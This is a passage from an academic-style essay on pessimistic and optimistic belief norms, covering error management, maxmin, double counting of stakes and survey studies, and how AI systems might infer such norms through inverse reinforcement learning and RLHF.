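The captain's pessimism is a precaution. Lu, Fang and Qiu (2022) studied an everyday version of it in *Rejecters Overestimate the Negative Consequences They Will Face From Refusal*. In the first of their seven studies, 209 people imagined either refusing a friend's request for help with designing a logo or being the friend who was refused. Those who imagined refusing expected more anger, harsher judgements and more gossip than those who imagined being refused reported.

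Lu and colleagues attribute this to "worryful thinking", the opposite of wishful thinking, in which the desire to avoid a harm makes it seem larger. Their later studies support the explanation. The overestimation disappeared when people had agreed to the request, when the person they refused had little power over them, and when the two were unlikely to interact much again. If the cause were merely that people were too focused on themselves, the overestimation should have persisted in all three cases. The precaution has a drawback, since people who exaggerate the consequences of saying no will agree to things they would rather not do.

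Pessimism can also be a form of self-motivation, which *Motivational pessimism and motivated cognition* defines as biasing one's beliefs to motivate oneself. For example, a student convinces herself that she will fail an exam, so she studies. According to EBSCO's *Pessimism (psychology)*, Norem and Cantor found in 1986 that people who habitually cope with anxiety this way performed best when they pictured themselves performing poorly. The student's case is the reverse of James's cases, where faith in a fact helps create it, because her fear of failing helps prevent failure. If the strategy works, her belief becomes less accurate as she studies. But she may not need the belief, because she can vividly picture failing while putting the chance of it at 10 percent.

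The remaining kind of pessimism protects against disappointment. Bad news hurts more when it is unexpected, and *Bracing for Loss* describes how people prefer to prepare for a possible bad outcome as it approaches. They do this mainly when the consequences would be severe, and tend to stay optimistic when the consequences would be mild. A patient waiting for a biopsy result may tell herself that it will be cancer. She gains nothing by acting on this belief, but a bad result would hurt less because she expected it.

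Suppose each of these people tells an assistant that things will go badly. If the assistant treats the patient's remark as a request for precautions, it might cancel the holiday she was looking forward to. If it reassures the student with an accurate forecast, she may stop studying. An accurate forecast could help the person afraid to refuse a favour, because her fear leads her to give up time she could have kept. It may be hard to tell from someone's choices alone which kind of pessimism they have.

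### Error management

Error management theory is an evolutionary explanation of why people might err towards seeing danger. Anyone judging under uncertainty will sometimes make mistakes, either false alarms or misses. Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* that if one kind of mistake was regularly more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one. Smoke detectors work on the same principle, since a few false alarms over burnt toast are better than one missed fire.

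Their main example is an animal that sees a long thin shape in the grass. If correct judgements cost nothing, it should treat the shape as a snake when

P(e | snake) / P(e | stick) > [P(stick) × cost of a false alarm] / [P(snake) × cost of a miss]

Here e is what the animal sees, and the left-hand side is the probability that a snake would look like that divided by the probability that a stick would. Suppose there are nine sticks for every snake, and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm while a miss does 50. The right-hand side is then (0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 50) = 0.18. The animal should jump away even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like that, because the left-hand side is then 0.2.

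People can also be biased towards doubt. Haselton and Nettle argue that for an ancestral woman, wrongly trusting a man's commitment was often more harmful than wrongly doubting it, so selection would have favoured scepticism. Whether people are paranoid or optimistic in a given part of life should therefore depend on which mistake harmed their ancestors more.

Multiplying both sides of the rule by the prior odds of a snake (one to nine) turns it into a rule about the animal's credence: jump if the probability of a snake is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. The captain's rule of turning to starboard at any credence above 0.09 came from the same calculation. An animal that follows the rule needn't overestimate the chance of a snake. Haselton and Nettle still count it as adopting a belief, because they define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if something were true. Like Peirce's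 definition, this removes the difference between the two captains. *The subtleties of error management* objects that if the bias is only in behaviour, the theory reduces to a version of expected utility theory.

Some of the evidence suggests that estimates themselves are shifted. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments by Neuhoff in which listeners judged sounds growing louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that were fading. But a bias that evolved because it was useful may not be useful now, since it was shaped by the consequences of errors in ancestral life.

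Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, offers a model of how such a shift could happen in the mind. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain or lose. In Rigoli's model a belief forms in two unconscious stages. The mind first works out the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. It then calculates the expected value of accepting each one:

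V(A) = Σ V(A, H) × P(H | O)

A is a hypothesis the person might accept, H ranges over the hypotheses that might be true, O is what the person has observed, and V(A, H) is the value of accepting A when H is true. The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest expected value. Their confidence in it is its expected value minus the runner-up's.

With the numbers used earlier for the captain, accepting port has an expected value of −20 and accepting starboard −8. He therefore consciously believes that starboard is right, with a confidence of 12, although his unconscious credence in port is still 0.8. His confidence would be 24 if all the stakes doubled, so it isn't a probability. If the model is right, a system shouldn't treat a person's stated confidence as a credence. If it combined the captain's confidence with his fear of a wreck, it would count the wreck twice.

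Rigoli presents the model as a way to make the idea of motivated reasoning precise, not as proof that people reason this way. He notes that researchers still disagree about how much motivation contributes to belief.

### Counting the stakes twice

A householder can count the stakes twice, as the captain did when he let his dread of a wreck raise his credence in one. Suppose a woman who lives by a river can put up a flood barrier for the season, which costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the river flooded.

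| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | −10 | −10 |
| No barrier | −100 | 0 |

The barrier is worth its cost if the probability of a flood is above 10 percent. The evidence supports 6 percent, so going without has an expected loss of 6, and she should save her money. But she believes in assuming the worst, so she doubles the odds of a flood from 6:94 to 12:94, which is a probability of 12/106, or about 11.3 percent. Her expected loss without the barrier now seems to be 11.3, so she pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 6.

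Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, has a general model of people like her. They choose by expected utility, but what they stand to gain or lose affects their beliefs as if it were evidence:

π(s) ∝ p(s) × e^(ψf(s))

Here p(s) is the probability that a disinterested person would give to state s, f(s) is the believer's payoff in that state, and π(s) is the probability the believer gives it. The number ψ is positive for optimists, negative for pessimists and zero for realists. A ψ of about −0.007 doubles the odds of a loss of 100. If she had 200 to lose, the same ψ would quadruple the odds and raise her probability of the loss to about 20 percent.

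In this model, her belief also changes when her interests do. Once the barrier is up, a flood would cost her nothing more, so her estimate goes back to 6 percent although she has learned nothing. If a neighbour then offers her 7 for the barrier, she will accept, because she now expects to lose only 6 without it. Once she has sold it, her estimate rises again and she buys another for 10, so she loses 3 each time this happens.

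Inflating a belief can still lead to a good decision. Suppose her sister never calculates expected utilities and puts up a barrier only when she thinks a flood is more likely than not. A needless barrier wastes 10, while a missing one costs 90 more than the barrier would have. She can account for this difference by multiplying the odds of a flood by nine. If the evidence supports a 6 percent chance, she then believes the chance is about 36 percent. That is below half, so she correctly puts up no barrier. Her belief is much less accurate than that of the woman who doubled the odds, but she makes the better decision because she counts the stakes only once.

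The sister's method fails when someone else uses her number. An assistant that treated her 36 percent as a credence and calculated the expected loss would get 36 and buy the barrier at once. A system that learns a pessimistic norm from its user therefore also has to learn how the user uses the resulting belief.

Double counting can also happen between people. At the end of Liefgreen and colleagues' study, the forecasters translated warnings into probabilities. They generally gave higher probabilities when the warning concerned a severe impact, even though many of them had exaggerated the likelihood of severe impacts in their own warnings. If a forecaster doubles the odds of a flood and a householder who reads the warning doubles them again, a 6 percent chance becomes 20 percent before anyone has considered the cost of a flood barrier.

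Liefgreen and colleagues would prefer perfectly calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 6 percent chance happen 6 percent of the time. People could then decide for themselves how likely an event must be before they act. But the researchers doubt that perfect calibration is achievable, and argue that a forecaster who is unsure of the probability can reasonably lean towards the less harmful error.

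### Caution without an inflated probability

There is a way to be cautious about an uncertain probability without exaggerating it. Suppose the river's records are short and the flood models disagree, so that the evidence supports only a range from 3 to 12 percent. The rule known as maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, applies to such cases. For each act, the person calculates the expected utility under every probability in the range and notes the lowest result. She then chooses the act whose lowest result is highest:

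choose the a that maximizes min over P in C of Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

C is the set of probabilities she takes seriously. With the barrier, she loses 10 whatever the probability of a flood. Without it, her expected loss is between 3 and 12. The worst case is 10 with the barrier and 12 without, so she puts it up. If someone asks her how likely a flood is, she can honestly answer "between 3 and 12 percent".

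Maxmin leads to the same choice here as doubling the odds, but the choices can differ when the evidence improves. If new measurements narrow the range to between 5 and 7 percent, the worst-case expected loss without the barrier is 7, and the woman using maxmin no longer buys it. The woman who doubles the odds still buys it, however good the evidence for 6 percent becomes.

Critics of maxmin object that it uses only the worst end of the range. If nineteen flood models put the risk at 3 percent and one puts it at 12, the rule recommends the same choice as if all twenty had put it at 12. The choice of range therefore matters a great deal. With an upper end of 9 percent, the householder wouldn't buy the barrier, and the rule doesn't determine whether 9 or 12 is correct. Someone who badly wants to be cautious can stretch the range instead of inflating a credence.

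The rule can also make people turn down bets that look attractive. Suppose a neighbour accepts the same range, but his house is safe on high ground. A ticket that pays 100 if the river floods is worth only 3 to him in the worst case, so he won't buy it for 7. He won't sell one for 7 either, because in the worst case he would expect to pay out 12. Anyone with a single credence would be willing to take at least one side of this bet. Critics add that people who follow the rule may make a plan and then want to abandon it when new information arrives, and may even pay to avoid the information.

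The most relevant criticism of maxmin is that it may be double counting in another form. If 6 percent is the householder's best estimate within the range, she is again paying 10 to avoid an expected loss of 6. Defenders of maxmin reply that the evidence doesn't support any best estimate, and that settling on 6 percent would mean claiming to know more about the river than she does. That is a good reply when the records are short and the models disagree, but not when the evidence supports 6 percent.

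## How stable and coherent these prescriptions are

People recommend optimism to a newlywed and pessimism in an epidemic. They may hold both norms firmly, or a slightly different question may have changed their answers. In the second case, an AI system that learned these norms would learn little more than the effect of the survey's wording.

A norm can prove unreliable in several ways. People may endorse it when a question is worded one way but not another, or condemn others for reasoning the way they themselves do. They may hold it because of a factual mistake, such as overestimating how much good optimism does. Or they may give it up after hearing the case against it. A norm can avoid one of these problems and still have another. For example, someone could recommend optimism however the question is worded, but only because they overestimate its benefits.

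### Optimism under different wordings

Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008), in *Prescribed Optimism*, asked 383 people to imagine a financial investment, an application for an academic award, an operation or a dinner party. A third of them rated whether the main character should ideally be pessimistic, accurate or optimistic, on a scale from −4 to 4. Their average answer was 1.12, and "moderately optimistic" was nearly twice as common as "accurate". Even those who scored as pessimists on a personality questionnaire recommended optimism.

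The other participants predicted how optimistic the character, or they themselves, would actually be. Both averages were 0.82. So participants seemed to think that people's predictions were already too optimistic to be accurate, and that they should be even more optimistic.

Miller, Park and colleagues (2021) suspected that this result depended on the word "optimistic", which can describe a mood or an outlook as well as an estimate. For *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, they ran three studies with 663 students at the University of Iowa, using three of the same stories. In one, Lisa's paper might win an award, and she can no longer change it. Half of the 331 students in the first study answered the original question, whether it would be best for Lisa to be optimistic or pessimistic about winning. The other half said whether she should underestimate, accurately estimate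 or overestimate her chances. Both scales ran from −2 to 2, with accuracy at zero.

| Story | Optimistic or pessimistic? | Overestimate or underestimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Award | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| Surgery | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Investment | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Average | 0.37 | −0.23 |

With the old question, 53 percent of answers favoured optimism. With the new one, only 20 percent favoured people overestimating their chances, and the average answer was that they should slightly underestimate them.

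In the second study, 124 students recommended optimism both in how the characters should feel about their chances and in how they should think about them, so the contrast between feeling and thinking wasn't the cause. In the third study, 208 students said both how optimistic the characters should feel and how they should estimate the likelihood. The two questions were on the same page, yet the averages were 0.34 for feeling and −0.24 for estimating.

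Most students who saw the questions together gave answers that didn't match, although they could easily have made them match. They probably wanted Lisa to be hopeful without overrating her odds, which is a fairly coherent view even though the norm seems to change with the wording. A system that took "Lisa should be optimistic" as an instruction to raise its estimate would move it in the opposite direction from the one these students recommended.

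### Two senses of "believe"

The word "believe" may be ambiguous in a similar way. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, tested whether ordinary people use it for more than one state of mind. In their example, Jane and Jack both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has studied American politics and uses her belief to predict what markets will do. Jack believes it because of his political identity and because it shows his friends which side he is on.

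Vesga and colleagues looked for three signs that people distinguish beliefs that aim at accuracy, like Jane's, from beliefs with social or emotional purposes, like Jack's. First, it should seem natural to give Jane's belief a probability, while Jack simply believes. Second, Jane should seem able to decide to look into whether a Republican will win, while Jack should seem able to decide to believe that one will. Third, people should tend to say that Jane "thinks" it and Jack "believes" it. In three studies with 1,843 American adults, all three signs distinguished the two kinds of belief, even when their content and the believer's certainty were the same.

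The distinction could change how we interpret the case of Brian, the newlywed whom people considered justified in believing that there was no chance of divorce. People may have been thinking of a belief like Jack's, which expresses commitment to his wife. Brian could hold that belief and still think, as Jane would, that the odds are poor. In that case, an assistant that kept its estimate at 60 percent wouldn't violate any norm that people endorse for Brian.

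This is only a possible explanation, because Vesga and colleagues studied how people describe the beliefs of others, not which beliefs they recommend. It also doesn't explain why Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants raised a number on a slider, since people would naturally express a belief like Jane's as a number.

### Condemning an inference one also makes

Suppose a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. An observer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the man is the doctor, because most doctors are men. The observer also thinks doctors are four times as likely as nurses to perform surgery (nurses do perform some, such as removing skin cancers). If the observer learns that the man has performed surgery, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that he is the doctor by four, from 7:3 to 28:3, or about 90 percent. If the observer learns instead that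 the woman has performed surgery, the odds that she is the doctor also rise fourfold, but only to 12:7, or about 63 percent, because they started at 3:7.

Many people find this conclusion offensive when someone else draws it. In the first study in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018), 93 percent of 199 participants said that a man and a woman who had each performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. They then read about a person who said that the man was more likely to be one. On a seven-point scale, they rated this statement an average of 2.28 for being fair, just, accurate and intelligent. In another study, participants who could share 30 cents with such a person gave an average of 4 cents, compared with 10 cents for someone who had said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be the doctor.

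But people who estimated the probabilities themselves reached much the same conclusion as the person others had criticized. Those who learned that the man had performed surgery put the chance that he was the doctor at 86 percent on average, and those who learned that the woman had performed surgery put the chance that she was the doctor at 78 percent. Bayes' rule, applied to their own earlier estimates, gives 88 and 72 percent.

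In the last study, the same 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated the chance that a man, or a woman, who had talked to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot. Their estimates averaged 90 percent for the man and 68 percent for the woman. After some trivia questions, 79 percent said that a man and a woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and participants generally criticized the person who disagreed. Cao and colleagues calculate that 71 percent used the difference between the sexes in their own estimates but rejected it when choosing which judgement to agree with.

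Some of these people may have been consistent. In the earlier study of people's own estimates, up to 41 percent thought that nurses never perform surgery. Anyone who thinks so should say that the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors, since both would then certainly be doctors. Cao and colleagues also suggest that participants may have reasonably inferred that someone who volunteers that the man is more likely to be the doctor is more likely to be a sexist than a careful statistician. That inference would justify a low opinion of the speaker, but it wouldn't explain why participants themselves chose "equally likely".

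The norm is also narrower than a ban on using group statistics. At least a third of participants agreed that a man who had carved up a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done the same, and participants were close to neutral about a person who said so. Results were similar for firefighters and construction workers. Yet men make up a similar share of butchers and doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that doctors' high status, or efforts to bring more women into such professions, may explain the difference. A system that learned from the doctor case to ignore sex when guessing someone's job would be applying a rule that many of the same people don't accept for butchers.

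Cao and colleagues begin with Google's translation software, which turned two Turkish sentences into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse", although Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". A user might guess that the doctor is a man and still object to the translation. The software would write "he" if it learned from her guesses but not if it learned from her complaints. She may well have one norm for private estimates and another for what people say aloud. In that case the software could satisfy both by keeping the statistics in its estimate and offering her both pronouns. But Cao and colleagues' participants called the statement about the doctor inaccurate as well as unfair, so many of them weren't objecting only to someone saying it.

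### Whether optimism works

Some people recommend optimism because they think it helps. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested both whether people think this and whether they are right. In the first experiment, 80 people read the stories that Armor and colleagues had used, along with each character's true chance of success. Jane, for example, has just invested in a new business that has a 65 percent chance of succeeding. Participants said what Jane should think her chance was. They could then revise the figure, once supposing she had important decisions to make based on it, and once supposing she needed motivation to work hard. They recommended more optimism when she needed motivation than when she had decisions to make.

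In another experiment, people expected optimism to help more when someone's actions strongly influenced the outcome. This counts against the idea that they believe positive thinking magically attracts success. It may also help explain why the Iowa students didn't want Lisa to overestimate her chances, since she could no longer do anything to improve them.

It is reasonable to want accuracy for decisions and optimism for effort, but Jane has to use the same beliefs for both. Suppose she can put another $10,000 into the business. She would gain $4,000 if the business succeeds and lose the full $10,000 if it fails. With a 65 percent chance of success, she should expect to lose $900. But if she has talked herself up to 80 percent in order to keep working, she will expect to gain $1,200 and invest the money. An assistant could encourage her and still use the 65 percent estimate for her finances.

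Tenney and colleagues then tested how much optimism helps. They gave some participants feedback on a practice test to make them more or less optimistic about the real one, which involved guessing people's ages or doing mathematics. Other participants predicted how much difference this would make. Optimism made people persist longer, but it improved their performance less than the predictors expected. Predictors still overestimated its importance when they had other information to consider, so the error wasn't just because the researchers had drawn their attention to optimism.

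The mistake is easy to make, since optimistic students often do get better marks. But one reason is that able students have grounds for optimism. An older experiment that Tenney and colleagues describe separates persistence from performance more clearly. In 1990, Bouffard-Bouchard told some of 64 undergraduates that they were better than their peers at a verbal task, and told others that they were worse. The first group attempted more problems but didn't solve more of them correctly.

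So the usual reason for recommending optimism is partly wrong, though how much that matters depends on the task. Persistence alone won't help much in a short timed test, but it may be most of what a job hunter needs after twenty rejections. Persistence can also do harm, since people are sometimes better off giving up a goal they can't reach.

A person who recommends optimism only to raise test scores should recommend less of it after learning of these results. Someone who thinks Adam owes it to John to believe in his innocence has no such reason to reconsider, because she never claimed that Adam's belief would improve John's chances. To predict how people would respond to new facts, a system needs to know the reasons for their prescriptions as well as the prescriptions themselves.

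### Keeping or dropping a rule after argument

The most direct tests of whether people keep a rule after thinking about it use axioms of choice, the basic rules from which expected utility theory follows. These aren't norms for belief, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about Adam or Brian. But they show how hard it is to tell a mistake from a considered disagreement.

The best-known case is a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery has 100 tickets, and the prizes below are in millions of dollars. People choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

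| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A guarantees a million, and then choose D over C. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under the sure-thing principle, an axiom proposed by the American statistician Leonard Savage, people should ignore tickets that pay the same in both options. Anyone who prefers A to B should then prefer C to D.

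Savage himself violated the principle at a symposium in Paris in 1952. He later changed his preference and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais thought there was no error to correct, because a guaranteed million has a special value.

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave people arguments about the principle and found that many still violated it. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people who had a financial incentive to choose according to their real preferences. Overall, the arguments did not move people towards the principle. People's violations became more systematic and fitted Allais's reasoning in a way they hadn't before. If the violations had been slips, the arguments should have made them rarer, but they seem instead to have helped some people work out what they preferred.

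In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) came to a more favourable conclusion about the axioms. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, which rules they would like used to make choices for them. One was transitivity, which requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Participants selected each of six standard axioms about 85 percent of the time. They selected the opposite rules, such as choosing C over A in that case, only about 10 percent of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

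The participants then chose between lotteries that often lead people to break the axioms. Those who had selected an axiom broke it as often as those who hadn't. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between an axiom they had selected and their choices, and let them change either, both or neither. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent of cases, gave up the axiom in 13 percent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 percent.

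These averages combine axioms that people treat quite differently. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data for each axiom separately. People were reliably more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A again when C is unavailable.

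In a separate online study by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people revised their choices to fit the independence axiom, which is closely related to Savage's principle, in 31 percent of cases. They revised their choices to fit its opposite equally often, so the 31 percent is not good evidence that they were correcting mistakes.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Those who selected the axiom and then broke it corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. This confirms the earlier result, but the effect is smaller. At the start, 51 percent of participants had selected the opposite rule, and many of them may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

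Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people don't correct their violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, in which case the violations reflect a norm, or the axiom may be too complicated for them to recognize that they have broken it, in which case the violations reflect a bias. Humphrey and Kruse's results favour the first explanation, since many of their participants still disagreed after hearing the argument. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) also mentions critics who think Nielsen and Rehbeck's method may exaggerate the appeal of the axioms.

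A similar experiment on belief could begin by asking people whether Adam's estimate of John's innocence should follow the evidence. Some might say yes but then prescribe a higher estimate than the evidence supports. They would see their two answers side by side, along with Clifford's argument and a case for loyalty, and could revise either answer.

There is some reason to expect people to correct these prescriptions less often than they correct violations of transitivity. Violating transitivity takes three separate choices, so people can do it without noticing, but Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants already knew that they were departing from the most accurate figure. They may not have noticed the consequences of doing so, however. The householder who keeps selling her flood barrier and buying it back might abandon her rule of assuming the worst once she sees what it costs her. A good test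 of reflection would therefore show people the consequences of a norm as well as the arguments about it.

### Differences between people, times and places

People disagree about whether motivated reasoning is acceptable. *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, reports studies in which participants said whether goals other than accuracy should guide their factual beliefs. Many approved of social, emotional and especially moral goals. Participants who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved showed no sign of one.

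So these people's stated norms, unlike those of many of Cao and colleagues' participants, corresponded to how they reasoned. But given a moral motive, even people who said they valued unbiased reasoning were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when it supported the conclusion they favoured. People may also come to approve of the way they already think, so the correspondence doesn't show that the norm causes the reasoning. An assistant could still use it. If a user approves of believing what feels good, the assistant has reason to be more careful in relying on his account of how well a job interview went.

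An assistant could ask each user about such attitudes, but an answer is useful only while the person still holds it. Miller, Park and colleagues compared answers that students gave within one session, and Cao and colleagues compared answers within a single study. Neither group asked the same people again months later, so their results show how well a person's answers fit together at one time but not whether they last. Brian might give one answer as a newlywed of 19 and quite another at 40, and the research described here gives an assistant no basis for deciding how often to ask him.

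The evidence about culture is also thin. In Armor and colleagues' study, 23 Asian participants prescribed less optimism than the other ethnic groups did, averaging 0.72, but the difference was too weak to rely on. Miller and colleagues point out that people in Eastern and Western cultures differ in how optimistic they are, but that their own studies can't show whether these groups also differ in what they prescribe. Most of the weather forecasters from four South-East Asian countries rejected the practice of raising a likelihood because the impact would be severe. But no American or European group answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether that reflects the forecasters' culture or their profession.

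## Learning norms from behaviour, approval and explanation

Besides asking people what someone ought to believe, a system could learn their epistemic norms from what they do, which of its replies they approve of, and how they explain and criticize reasoning.

### Behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the system watches someone act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the method's largest published use. A model learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

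These methods assume that people tend to choose acts with a high value. The value of act a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the act leads to state s′, V(s′) is the value of that state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. If a woman acts on her own beliefs, p is her credence. Her choices show which acts have a higher Q for her, but every Q depends on both her credences and her values, so the choices alone don't separate the two.

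Economists often separate people's beliefs from their preferences by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's credences match the real probabilities. That assumption may be good enough for predicting how a tax will affect car sales. But a system trying to learn how someone forms beliefs can't start by assuming that she forms them accurately.

Suppose three women live by the same river, where the evidence supports a 6 percent chance of a flood, and each pays 10 for a flood barrier. Ruth is a pessimist who doubles the odds. Sara believes the evidence, but her house contains irreplaceable family papers, so a flood would be twice as bad for her. Tess thinks the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, and she chooses by the worst case, which is the maxmin rule.

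| | Probability of a flood | Loss in a flood | Expected loss without a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 11.3% | 100 | 11.3 |
| Sara | 6% | 200 | 12 |
| Tess | 3 to 12% | 100 | 12 at worst |

Watching Sara, Tess and Ruth at other prices wouldn't help much. Sara and Tess would both stop buying above 12. Ruth would stop at 11.3, but so would a woman with accurate beliefs who stood to lose 188, because 6 percent of 188 is about 11.3.

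A system that assumed rational expectations would mistake Ruth for that woman. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns that when a model leaves something out, the reward it learns can absorb people's beliefs. Nobody would notice the mistake while conditions stayed the same. But if the water company announced that it would open a dam, which was certain to flood the houses, the system would spend up to 188 of Ruth's money to prevent a loss of 100.

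People's credences are easier to infer when their values are already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025). A server wants to win the game, so the researchers could set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some further assumptions, they could then infer how servers believed the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

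A forecast with a penalty for inaccuracy works in a similar way, because the penalty determines what the forecaster stands to lose. One common rule charges (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, where q is the stated probability. Someone with a credence of p has an expected penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q = p. Sara would therefore say 6 percent and Ruth 11.3 percent.

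Tess's forecast would be similar to Ruth's. If she also applies her worst-case rule to the penalty, she will say 12 percent, because for any forecast below 50 percent her expected penalty is highest at the top of her range. Better measurements would distinguish them, since Tess would not buy a barrier if the range around 6 percent were narrow enough, but Ruth still would.

Even then, the system wouldn't have learned whether Ruth's pessimism is a bias or a norm. Her forecast might not even show her pessimism, because she might say 6 percent when she is paid for accuracy and still assume the worst about her own house.

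### Goals and ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is much more general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all her rationality, irrationality and biases. An explanation of her behaviour is any pair for which

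planner(goals) = behaviour

For every possible set of goals, some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) would produce exactly the behaviour a person shows. So even an observer who could predict everything the person does couldn't work out what they want from that behaviour alone.

Some of these explanations are absurd. Ruth might have no goals and buy barriers regardless. Her only goal might be to do exactly what she does, which would make her perfectly rational. Or she might want her house to flood and always pick the act that serves her goals worst. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant, but the proof relies on assumptions about how the person chooses, so it doesn't rule out a Ruth who chooses badly in every environment.

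When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation, and show that this doesn't help. Any complete description of Ruth's goals and planner can generate her behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into the absurd explanation that she only wants to do what she does. That explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one available. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the explanation that Ruth wants a flood is about as simple as the explanation that she fears one.

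The sensible explanation of a shopper's choices is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of her goals. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible explanation would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but they would first need to know which explanation was sensible.

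People infer each other's goals every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. A system needs such assumptions too, and in Ruth's case they determine how it treats her pessimism. If it attributes the pessimism to the planner, it will discard it along with her mistakes in order to serve her goals. If it attributes the pessimism to her goals, it has to treat believing the worst as something she wants for its own sake. Neither interpretation fits Ruth, who simply thinks this is how one ought to judge danger.

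Researchers who try to learn people's biases along with their goals have made different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who assumed a short list of possible biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. Another group assumed that people are close to rational and learned the planning process itself. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on a theory that people save attention by planning with a simplified picture of the world.

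Most such methods also assume that the way a person chooses stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption, which would matter if Ruth bought her barrier in her first year by the river and has since learned how rarely it floods.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) has a more modest aim. It examines what an AI agent might do next, given everything its past behaviour leaves uncertain about its view of the world. The same approach would suit the three women. If the water company were about to open the dam, Ruth and Tess would pay at most 100 to save their houses, and Sara up to 200. A system that couldn't tell which of them it was serving could spend up to 100 and ask before spending more.

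### Approval

Many language models learn from people's approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

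where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers and β represents how reliably raters choose the one with the higher score.

Suppose a user asks whether a friend took some missing money, and 75 percent of raters prefer a reply that leans towards innocence to one that gives the plain estimate. With β set to 1, the two replies' scores will differ by about 1.1. The difference is the same whether these raters think people owe their friends the benefit of the doubt, misread the bank records, or merely found the reply kinder. Training therefore passes on the raters' mistakes along with their standards.

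Learning from approval can also exaggerate people's biases. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated raters who preferred an answer showing a cognitive bias in three out of four comparisons. A model trained on these comparisons in the usual way gave the unbiased answer only about 2 percent of the time, although raters had preferred that answer a quarter of the time. When the comparisons were evenly split, the model gave the unbiased answer 48 percent of the time. On a question that divides people, such as whether to think better of a friend than the evidence allows, a model could adopt the norm of whichever side most raters took.

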